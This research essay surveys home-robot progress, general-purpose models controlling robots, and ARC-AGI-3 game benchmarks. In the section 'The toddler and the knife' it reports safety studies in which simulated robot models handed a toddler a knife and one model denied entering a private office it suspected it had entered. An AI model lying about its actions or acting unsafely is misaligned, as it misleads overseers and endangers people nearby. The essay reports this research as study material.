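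*Pi0.5 (pi-zero-point-five)*, an online summary of the model, reports that the company tested it in three rental homes in San Francisco, and that adding more training homes stopped helping much after about 100. With that many, the model did about as well as a comparison model that had trained in the test homes themselves, so its remaining failures had little to do with the homes being new.

Figure's results suggest something similar. Fox (2026) explains in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that earlier versions of Helix learned from data collected where the robot would work, and that Helix 2.5 needed only half as much data on the chore as a comparable Helix 02 behaviour. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in 30 unfamiliar homes as the older model did at a single familiar site. For chores that a robot has practised heavily elsewhere, a new home now seems to be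 a fairly small part of the difficulty. This is encouraging for the coffee test, although tests in three homes and in 30 homes in one region are limited evidence.

The two companies' scores aren't comparable, because Physical Intelligence gave partial credit for unfinished tasks and Figure did not. A robot that puts three of four dishes in the sink gets most of the credit under the first system and none under the second. Spider's Web reports that Apple trained HALO, the system that reached 91% in real interiors, in 1,000 virtual homes, which is a much cheaper way to get variety than renting real ones. HALO's score is also hard to compare with the others, because a percentage depends on the task and scoring rules, and walking to the right piece of furniture is much easier than folding four towels.

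In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π\*0.6, a model intended to make robots more reliable. A robot running it made espresso drinks all day on a professional machine. The model first learned by copying demonstrations, as most VLAs do. Then the robot attempted the task itself while a person watched and took over when it went wrong, which gave the model examples of how to recover. Finally, the model learned from its own successes and failures. A second network estimated how close the robot was to finishing at each moment, and the training favoured actions that brought it closer than expected.

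On the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled the amount of work the robot finished per hour and roughly halved its failures. It also uses the kind of data that Encord's coffee-pouring operator deletes, because a robot that learns from mistakes can learn from a spill. However, making espresso all day on one machine is close to the opposite of the coffee test. It shows that a robot can reliably handle the portafilter, grounds and cup after enough practice with that equipment, but not that it would recognise a moka pot.

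The company's later model, π0.7, comes closer to combining the two. It can follow multi-stage instructions in unseen environments, including instructions that involve various kitchen appliances. It also enabled one robot to fold laundry without any data from that robot for the task, by transferring the skill from other robots. The appliance result is probably the most relevant one here to the coffee test, because an unfamiliar appliance is what makes the brewing steps hard. However, the claim covers a wide range of difficulty, since an appliance can be as simple as a toaster with one lever.

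### Cleaning at $30 an hour

Some robots already do paid work in strangers' homes. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company, began offering humanoid cleaners in July 2026. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the company selects customers from applicants and charges them $30 an hour. According to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, the pilot is open to 1,000 households, and the robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the rubbish.

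*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026), a Reuters report, describes the commercial bet as succeeding in cluttered and unpredictable homes, where earlier automation struggled. But *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) explains that a person at a central location operates each robot, with help from AI. The company usually sends two robots to a home, so a visit usually takes two operators.

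The low price doesn't show that the robots do most of the work themselves. If $30 covers both robots, each brings in $15 an hour, which has to pay for an operator and a share of the minivan that brings them. CBS News reports that each robot costs $50,000 to make. Even if the operators worked for nothing, a robot would need more than 3,300 hours of cleaning to earn that back. The pilot probably makes more sense as a way to collect training data and find customers than as a business that already pays for itself.

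*Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 5 December 2026) describes a new company video, played at four times the original speed. In it, a robot makes a burger from start to finish in one continuous take and then cleans up. The single take rules out editing several attempts together but not a remote operator, and each of Tau's cleaning robots has one. The cooking is impressive, but it is good evidence of autonomy only if the company shows that nobody was steering the robot.

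NEO, a $20,000 home robot from the company 1X, also relies heavily on humans. 爱范儿 reports that remote operators wearing virtual reality headsets take over for nearly any task that is slightly complicated, such as fetching water from the fridge, loading the dishwasher or folding a sweater.

These services are still informative about the coffee test, because putting a person in control separates the limits of the robot's body from those of its judgement. A failed test doesn't show which of the two was at fault. If an operator can get a robot to clean a stranger's kitchen counter, its arms, hands and cameras are good enough for that job, and it lacks the ability to control them by itself. A teleoperated coffee test would be an inexpensive way to find out whether the same is true of making coffee. If a skilled operator couldn't unscrew a moka pot using the robot's hands, improving the model alone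 wouldn't get the robot through that step.

### Tests that somebody else set

The companies ran nearly all of the trials above themselves and chose the chores. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson offered an outside standard with the "Humanoid Olympic Games", a list of increasingly hard tasks that he demonstrated himself. An easier task was to open a door with a round knob, while a gold medal might require a robot to button a man's dress shirt and hang it up. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away, and that robots beat his tests within months.

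Physical Intelligence was one of the companies that took up the challenge. In December 2025, *The Robot Olympics Are Here* (Harvey, 2025) described the company's robot using the model π0.6 to attempt tasks with doors, keys and a greasy pan. Such tasks are useful evidence about dexterity, and Holson's forecast looks far too pessimistic. But the list was public in advance, so a company could train for each task and film it wherever it liked. Holson's tests therefore measure how quickly developers can teach a robot a difficult chore, not how well the robot works in a home it hasn't seen.

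RoboCup@Home, an annual competition for household robots, has independent referees and fixed rules. AIhub's *Competing in RoboCup@Home and winning the 2026 best paper award* is an interview with Raphael Memmesheimer, one of the 2026 competitors. Most tasks take place in a mock flat that teams can map in the days before the contest, so the robots know the layout. One long-standing task is closer to the coffee test because it takes place in a real restaurant the robots haven't seen. The robots have to notice customers who want service, take their orders and bring them the right things. This is something like the social half of Hall's test, although someone else prepares the order. Teams earn points for parts of a task, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the customer got everything.

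Two research benchmarks are also scored independently of the developers, but neither uses real unseen homes. One of them, the BEHAVIOR challenge, tests systems on 50 long household activities in simulated homes. The winning system in 2025 earned only 26% of the available credit, even though it was built on π0.5. Long chores with many different steps were evidently much harder than wiping up a spill. That result is a year old, and newer models may do considerably better.

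RoboArena tests models on real robot arms at several universities. Testers compare two models without knowing which is which, and they choose their own tasks, which makes it hard for developers to prepare for a particular one. The results rank the models but don't give success rates, so the top model could still fail most of the time. The arms are also fixed to tables, so RoboArena doesn't test whether a robot can find the kitchen in an unfamiliar home.

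A good independent test for homes would use blind testers, as RoboArena does, and about as many homes as the 30 in Figure's test. It would be expensive, and a company would have to lend its robot to people who might publish a bad result. Figure's published counts are therefore the best available data on complete chores in unseen homes, although they come from the robot's maker.

### Where the robots stand on the twelve steps

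The table compares these results with the twelve steps from the front door to the served cup. "Familiar" includes homes, offices and laboratories where the developers could practise or prepare.

| Step | Closest result in an unseen home | Closest result in a familiar place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ring or knock | None | None |
| 2. Explain itself and go in | None | Opening doors and using keys |
| 3. Find the kitchen | Walking around furniture within a room | Crossing cluttered spaces on instruction |
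| 4. Ask how the householder takes coffee | None, though robots have taken orders in an unseen restaurant | Taking spoken requests in a mock flat |
| 5. Identify the coffee maker | Using various kitchen appliances | Using an espresso machine it has practised on |
| 6. Find the coffee | Spotting toys left in plain view | Picking up coffee from a prepared spot |
| 7. Find a filter | None | None |
| 8. Fill the machine with water | None | Pouring water from a kettle |
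| 9. Measure and load the coffee | None | Filling a portafilter and pressing the grounds |
| 10. Start the brew | Operating other appliances | Starting a capsule or espresso machine |
| 11. Pour | None | Pouring from a pot or kettle |
| 12. Carry the cup to another room | Carrying toys and a basket | Carrying dishes across a kitchen |

In unseen homes, robots have done best at moving around and handling solid objects or cloth. They have made coffee almost entirely in familiar places. This isn't surprising, since spilled coffee can damage the carpet in a rented home, while a dropped towel can simply be picked up.

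Some of the empty cells probably reflect a lack of interest. Ringing a doorbell takes a small, gentle press on a fixed target, and a company could surely train a robot to do it if customers cared. Carrying a full cup is harder but resembles things robots already do. Figure's older model, Helix 02, carried fragile dishes while walking during a four-minute dishwasher task, which it completed without a reset or human help.

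An easy version of the coffee test may therefore be within reach. Suppose a robot starts in an unseen kitchen with a capsule machine on the counter and the capsules beside it. It has to recognise the machine, fill the tank, insert a capsule, place a cup and press the button. If it succeeded at each step 90% of the time, about Helix 2.5's rate with pillows and quilt corners, it would make coffee in roughly 59% of homes. No developer has shown that its robot reaches 90% on these steps in unfamiliar kitchens. But if a developer trained a robot on capsule machines as intensively as Figure trained on towels, a fair number of successes in 30 rented homes wouldn't be surprising.

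Steps 6 and 7 are a bigger obstacle to the full version. In Figure's trial, people supplied the toys, towels and basket, and the robot could rely on everything it needed being in the room. WFTV describes the harder challenge for home robots as entering an unfamiliar home, remembering where things are and finishing a task after something has changed. In a stranger's kitchen, the coffee may be behind a closed door, and there may be no filters. The robot has to keep track of where it has looked, decide when to stop looking, and then think of using a paper towel or asking the householder, none of which becomes easier when it gets better at folding towels.

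## Can a general-purpose AI model run a household robot?

General-purpose models can now choose most of the steps in a simple household chore, as long as something else controls the robot's movements. They are much worse at controlling a robot's hands directly, though they improved quickly in the last months of 2026. They also still make mistakes in interpreting rooms, some of them dangerous.

### A person as the robot's body

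In December 2025, LessWrong user philh followed Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions for making coffee. Because philh did the physical work, nearly every failure came from Claude's decisions or its reading of photographs. For example, it mistook a blue Thermos mug for a French press and misjudged which burner the saucepan was on. When philh resumed after a few days' break, Claude didn't seem to notice that many things in the kitchen had moved.

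A commenter counted three mistakes that Claude could not have got past without human help. Dividing the seven minutes that an experienced person might need by three gives one such failure per 2.3 minutes of human work. If failures come at random at that rate, the chance of finishing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes is

$$e^{-t/2.3}$$

The estimated success rate is 50% for a task of 1.6 minutes and about 5% for the full seven minutes. Because the estimate rests on only three failures, the commenter's 95% range for the task length with a 50% success rate ran from 33 seconds to 8 minutes. That range accounts for chance but not for the choice of flat or how much the man helped, and he admitted to cheating a little in Claude's favour.

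Some of Claude's apparent bad judgement came from the effort of looking around. The man walked past the kitchen door between two photographs and could have noticed it without turning his head, but Claude had to request every view. It tended to rely on what it had already seen, and once it had found a saucepan, it stopped looking for a kettle. A robot with a camera on its head would look around more easily, though the model would still have to decide to do it.

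Nobody ran the experiment with a person giving the instructions, so it has no human baseline. One commenter, who gives technical support for industrial equipment, thought a moderately skilled person would beat Claude, but by less than most people would expect. The commenter once asked a customer to check "the cables" and took 20 minutes to discover that one was missing.

Sonnet 4.5 is also an old model, and other people's attempts with newer ones had very different results. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made no real mistakes in a smaller, tidier flat. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both failed badly in another home, where Claude repeatedly told the user to press something that wasn't the espresso machine's power button, then suggested reporting the machine as broken because it wouldn't turn on. Each home was different, so these attempts can't rank the models, but they show that a recent model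 can still fail at the planning half of the coffee test.

### A language model with a set of skills

The man in London also supplied a sense of touch, which he used to judge how hard to turn a stove knob. The University of Edinburgh's coffee-making robot, an early attempt from 2025 to put a language model in a robot body, paired the model with force feedback, which lets an arm sense how hard it is pushing.

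Language models were used to direct robots before ChatGPT was released. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a Google system from April 2022 that used a language model to break chores into small steps. For cleaning up a spill, the steps included getting a rag and going to the spill, and the model could distinguish a rag from a poor substitute such as a placemat. Other software had to turn steps like "pick up a rag" into movements, which proved to be the bigger obstacle.

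HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech, works in a similar way but uses a far more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a humanoid robot still needs a vision-language-action model (VLA) between the planner and its motor skills, so they let Astra call the skills directly. They used a Unitree G1 robot and had no training data from the kitchen where it worked.

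The robot first explores the kitchen, with Astra choosing where it goes, and saves camera views, laser scans and its joint positions. Astra uses these to build a simulated copy of the kitchen, which lets it reason about places the robot can't currently see. When a person gives an instruction, Astra chooses a skill and a target, such as an object in the camera image or a point on the map. The skills are walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it. Each skill corrects small errors by retrying and reports the outcome, and Astra then chooses the next one.

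Huh and colleagues show a robot doing two chores. In one, the robot gathers all the coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws away cartons of spoiled milk and orange juice. In the other, someone asks for medicine that is out of sight. Astra uses its stored views to find the right drawer, and the robot opens it and hands over the medicine.

This is probably the closest thing yet to the search part of the coffee test. It supplies the memory that most VLAs lack, and the robot in Figure's trial never had to look inside furniture. But the two demonstrations are videos without success rates, so they don't show how often the robot fails. The clip of the robot taking an object out of a drawer runs at up to 14 times real speed. HomeBody also has no skill for pouring, pressing a switch or unscrewing a moka pot. Astra could decide to do these things, but somebody would have to build the skills first.

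### Moving the arm without ready-made skills

The alternative is for the model to choose the movements itself. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) reported tests of several language models on a range of robot bodies, with controls ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. The models made partial progress on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, but completed at most 5.5% of the tasks.

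Astra came out in September and did much better. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 attempts at each task. Each turn, Astra received three camera images and the positions of the arms. It had to estimate distances from the images and give a target position in metres for one or both hands. Ordinary software worked out the joint movements, and the next turn showed how far each hand had ended up from its target. Astra had up to 100 turns per attempt and no ready-made grasping command.

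It completed 22.5% of the tasks on average, more than any of the 40 specialised robot models on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, managed 19.3%, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 managed 6.9%. Being a large language model was not enough, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% with the same controls. The averages hide how differently Astra and DM0.5 performed:

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
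|---|---|---|
| Generalising to varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences of actions | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

DM0.5 is ahead in three of the five groups, and it would also have the higher average if the open-ended tasks were excluded, at about 24% to Astra's 20%. The comparison also slightly favours Astra, because Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a written description of each task and its scoring stages but didn't rerun the specialised models with that text.

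Results on individual tasks show the gap between knowing what to do and doing it even more clearly. Astra stacked blocks according to a verbal description in 40% of attempts, while no specialised model reached 3%. In a task based on mahjong, it could identify the tile that matched its opponent's play but never completed the task, while the best specialised model succeeded in 90% of attempts. Astra poured liquid into a cup in 4% of attempts, compared with 42% for the best specialised model. It never inserted tubes into a rack, while the best specialised model did so in 59% of attempts. Making coffee requires a lot of pouring and fitting parts together, so Astra was the wrong choice for the brewing steps even though it ranked first.

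It's less clear why Astra's movements fail. Zhang and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their results whether the cause is poor physical knowledge, poor perception or limits of the controls. If an arm stops two centimetres short of a cup, Astra may have misjudged the distance or been unable to correct the arm's approach in time.

They also tried Astra on real robot arms but stopped after it repeatedly made unsafe movements. Some of these damaged the hardware, but nobody was hurt. They had the impression that Astra understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

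*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of robot safety, cites this result and *Astranomy*, an NVIDIA study by Yang, Khetan and Zhang, as evidence that Astra beat the best VLAs at manipulation. 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), on general-purpose models as robot controllers, reports that Astra had a 66.3% success rate when it controlled a robot directly, again ahead of specialised models. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 22.5% on RoboDojo.

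By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Astra on RoboDojo with a score of 64.9%, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, according to DoNews' *从“刷分”打到“补缝”，机器人新竞赛升温* (2026). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot benchmarks into an index, and general-purpose language models now hold the top two places. Playground reports no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a large jump over the next three months. The weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in September may therefore be shrinking quickly, although Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

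### Learning from examples and practice

Hall's ten-year-old learns partly from demonstrations, but results conflict on whether these models also improve when someone shows them what to do. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one example of each task, set in a different layout, and compared 340 attempts with matching ones made without an example. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and hand positions, and to 12.9% when it was a text description. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were right only in the example's layout, or that it already understood the tasks but lacked the precision to do them.

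Examples helped Astra a great deal on a simulated humanoid robot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports results for walking, bending, picking things up and handing them over. On the four tasks that Astra completed in full both with and without examples, examples raised its successes from 85 to 109 out of 120 attempts. In *VICTR* (2026), a study of robots that learn from demonstrations without retraining, examples helped Astra less than they helped π0.5. Astra seems to benefit from examples in some settings, but nobody has established which.

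Practice can help a model control a robot, because the model can see the results of its own attempts. In NVIDIA's ASPIRE system, a model writes a program to control the robot, runs it, traces what went wrong and fixes the code. If the gripper drops a cup, the model can check whether it misidentified the cup or grasped it at the wrong point. The system saves working solutions in a library for later tasks. 凤凰网's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026) reports that ASPIRE reached 99% on the 80 simulated tasks of LIBERO-Pro after NVIDIA switched it to Astra. This is impressive, because specialised models such as π0 had failed completely when researchers moved objects in the original LIBERO. But the model can drop a cup any number of times in a simulator, which it couldn't do in a stranger's kitchen.

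Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) describes a benchmark of ten household and light industrial tasks for a simulated Unitree G1, including watering plants, loading a dishwasher and pouring water from a kettle through a coffee dripper. The model gets five practice attempts at each task and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then has to do the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The limited practice and new rooms make the benchmark more like the coffee test.

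GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, and most could usually play a given melody on a toy piano. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine. A model that can work out a chess move and play it with a robot hand may still be unable to put a plate in a rack. By contrast, Figure's Helix 02, which the company trained specifically for its robot, had already loaded a dishwasher with real dishes.

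### Sixty-five decisions in twenty minutes

Speed limits what a large model can do when it controls a robot directly, even if its aim improves. 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), on the robot industry's first fifty days with Astra, reports 18.56 seconds per decision. At that rate, a robot would get about 65 decisions in the 20 minutes that Manifold's version of the coffee test allows, even if its movements took no time. RoboDojo allows 100 decisions for a single task at a table. The same article reports that Astra put a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but that putting pens into a pen holder took it four hours and cost $55.

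HomeBody's approach needs far fewer decisions because one call can take the robot across the room. Sixty-five decisions would probably be plenty for twelve steps of coffee-making if the robot had a reliable skill for each step.

Some movements need corrections faster than any planner can supply. According to DoNews, a robot needs to adjust its grip 20 to 100 times a second to hold a slipping object, while Fable 5.2 updates its plan only once or twice a second. In an external test, a language model controlling a real robot arm in a board game dropped or misplaced pieces 14 times.

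Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog show the same weakness. In *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone and was about 20 times faster than the quickest human team at the tasks people had completed the year before. It could also position the dog behind a ball, which is mostly planning, but it was poor at controlling the push, which needs a new correction every time the ball rolls off course.

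For now, combining the two kinds of model often works better. 虎嗅网 reports that when Astra only reviewed a VLA's proposed movements, the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83%, even though the VLA was not retrained. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) also found that Astra did better in several manipulation studies when it worked with a learned movement model than when it issued every command itself. In some successful cases, Astra only had to set up the situation for the learned model to finish the job.

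Researchers disagree about whether this division will last. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could well do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, doubts that Astra will take over, because it is slow to react to sudden changes. Williams adds that Astra is far too large to run on the robot, so a household robot would probably still need a small local model for when the internet connection fails. A robot carrying hot coffee can't just freeze, so this seems a strong reason to keep some layers even if large models become much faster.

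### The toddler and the knife

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested whether good behaviour in conversation carries over to controlling a robot. They gave the five latest generally available Claude models six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and in a simulation where the model controlled a robot. In the written versions, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. In the simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had.

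The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they warn that the figures don't reflect real-world rates. The useful finding is the gap between the two versions, because the models and situations were the same in both.

Perception explains part of this gap. In a written scenario, the model reads that the person asking for something is a toddler. In the simulation, it has to notice this in the camera images, recognise that the robot is holding a knife, and connect the two. A text test skips these steps, so it measures only what the model would do if it understood the scene perfectly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings. Claude made the same kind of error, with milder consequences, when it mistook cocoa for coffee in London.

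The private office is harder to explain by poor vision alone. A robot may enter the wrong room because the model has misread the building, but if the model suspects it is in the wrong room and denies it, better vision won't fix that dishonesty.

Other experiments suggest that perception isn't the whole explanation. *SayDo* (2026) compares six models on eleven tasks with hidden hazards. Moving a knife off a cutting board, for instance, is helpful unless the only free surface is a child's toy box. It kept the information about the hazard the same in every setting, yet unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the model controlled a simulated robot. Missing information therefore can't explain the increase. Perception still might, because a picture may be harder to read than a sentence that contains the same information.

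*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) comes closer to separating the two by testing models in 91 simulated scenes with household hazards. Most of the general-purpose models recognised the danger when asked about it, but few refused the task when they were acting. In about half of the episodes that ended in harm, the model never mentioned the hazard or the potential victim. So the models could often see the danger but didn't check for it while doing a chore. A harness could perhaps help by asking about hazards before each action, though this would use up some of those 65 decisions.

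Vision-language-action models (VLAs) caused little harm in the same scenes only because they could rarely do the tasks. Improving a robot's physical skills would therefore make it more dangerous unless it also got better at accounting for the people around it. A tester who checks only for a cup of coffee in the living room would miss a kettle of boiling water left within a child's reach.

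## How well do general-purpose models learn small unfamiliar games?

Several groups have built small new games to test models, which is more practical than building a new kitchen for every test of a robot. Others have collected games so obscure that a model is unlikely to have read much about them. Most of these games take minutes instead of dozens of hours, and all of them pause while the model works out its next move. On games like these, the best models have improved very quickly. The top score on ARC-AGI-3, the best known of these benchmarks, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November.

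### Games without rules or goals

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games that ARC Prize built in its own studio. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and on each turn presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, the model's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then cover only how to reply.

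The player therefore has to experiment. Pressing a key might slide a square to the left, and touching one shape might rotate another, suggesting that the two have to match. The first level is a wordless tutorial, easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it. Later levels combine what the player worked out in earlier ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra playing a maze game, tu93, in a harness that let it write code. Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added rules for combat, and later a model of how the patrols moved.

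The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also tried not to imitate existing video games or each other's work. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

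Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden ones to test commercial models, with a small risk of leaks because the models run on their developers' servers. It keeps another 55 for its own competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and use mostly different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less with them. ARC Prize's earlier puzzles had given it reason to worry about such practice. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on them, the model's reasoning used the correct code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt didn't mention a code.

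For the human baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and a typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, so it doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all. As many as eight of the ten people who tried a game may have failed to complete it.

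### How the scoring works

A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people who were also playing for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of moves and takes the one in the middle, or just below the middle if the number is even. If that person needed $h_l$ moves on level $l$ and the model needed $a_l$, the model's score for the level is

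$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

A model that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. The 1.15 limits how much a model can gain from finding a shortcut. Later levels count more, because they require more understanding. If a game has $n$ levels and the model completes the first $k$, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

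with $S_l = 0$ for levels it doesn't complete. The first fraction is a cap, which stops a model from making up for missing levels by being very efficient on the others. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

Here is an invented example with five levels:

| Level | Person's moves | Model's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
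| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.42 out of a possible 15, or 29%. The cap of 10/15, or 67%, doesn't affect this result. The model completed four of the five levels and never took more than twice as many moves as the person, so a score of about 30% on ARC-AGI-3 can come from a fairly competent player.

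The human standard is also stricter than it sounds, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed the level. But the scoring is generous to machines in counting only moves, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without penalty.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

These are some of the official scores, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
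|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Smaller models still score much lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% in November.

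Part of the jump in September came from a change in the harness. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses older parts of the conversation when it gets too long (compaction). At the same "high" reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the first and 99.9% with the second. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best Standard score of 62.7%, so on these games keeping more of the earlier context helped much more than increasing reasoning effort.

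OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when it reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol using its own settings. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept them if the companies reported their settings and costs clearly. The adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people, who remember more than their notes from one move to the next. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the Standard harness, and it now publishes both kinds of result.

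With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected otherwise, predicting that a model might solve the games but would need much more exploration than a person. Astra kept its notes in a compact shorthand it invented while playing, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of changes.

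The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

It is unclear how much of the improvement reflects general ability. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns that a developer could raise a model's score by training it on huge numbers of similar, automatically generated games, which would count against the model on Chollet's measure. Outsiders can't check whether any company did this, but scores have risen fast enough to raise the question. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. That may well be right, but a set of unfamiliar games from a different studio would provide better evidence than ARC Prize's interpretation of how the model played.

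### What did NVIDIA's 100% measure?

On 21 August, before Astra came out, NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system AVO had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA described this as a rise from a 30% baseline, but AVO played the 25 public games, while the 30% was ARC Prize's result on hidden games.

AVO, short for Agentic Variation Operators, is a coding agent that NVIDIA had previously used to speed up software for its chips. In one run it worked for seven days without stopping. For ARC-AGI-3, it gave Opus 5 three main things:

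- a lasting memory of what it had tried and learned, so that it didn't have to explore the same thing twice
- a supervisor, which watched for signs that the agent was stuck and could steer it towards another strategy
- each screen as an exact grid of text, with no images

The model wasn't told the rules or goals. The agent completed all 183 levels in 6,624 moves, about 12% fewer than VISTA, another system that had completed them with Opus 5.

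This is a good result, but several things besides the agent system could explain the difference between 30% and 100%. The public games are easier by design. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the hidden ones. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* also announced the release of 342 step-by-step recordings of people playing the public games, so solutions are online. There is no sign that AVO used these recordings, but we can be less confident that the public games were unseen than that the hidden ones were. The reasoning settings differed too. NVIDIA warns in the same post that the two numbers don't measure AVO's contribution, and it later edited the wording to separate the public games more clearly from the hidden ones.

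ARC Prize doesn't appear to have answered NVIDIA directly, but its rules already barred scores on the public games from its official leaderboard, because it can't rule out that a system's designers used those games in their work. It released a harness that does well on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little such a score can mean. Outside teams can submit results to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported. In late November, neither leaderboard had an entry for AVO.

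The community leaderboard also shows that three systems had reached at least 99% on the public games in July, before AVO did, one of them for only $400. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% with Opus 5 and a minimal general-purpose harness, presumably on the public games as well. If so many different systems get nearly the same score, we can't learn much from the score about what is special in any of them.

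ARC Prize had earlier evidence that a harness can greatly raise a model's score on one game and not help on another. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while they had access to only three public games. On a variant of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on a third kind of game, the model scored 0% with or without it.

Astra's results in September nevertheless support NVIDIA's broader point. They compare two harnesses using the same model, hidden games and reasoning effort, a comparison missing from the AVO announcement. Better memory raised the score by 45 percentage points. The harness with better memory contained nothing specific to the games, so the gain didn't come merely from tuning.

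### Rebuilt games and generated games

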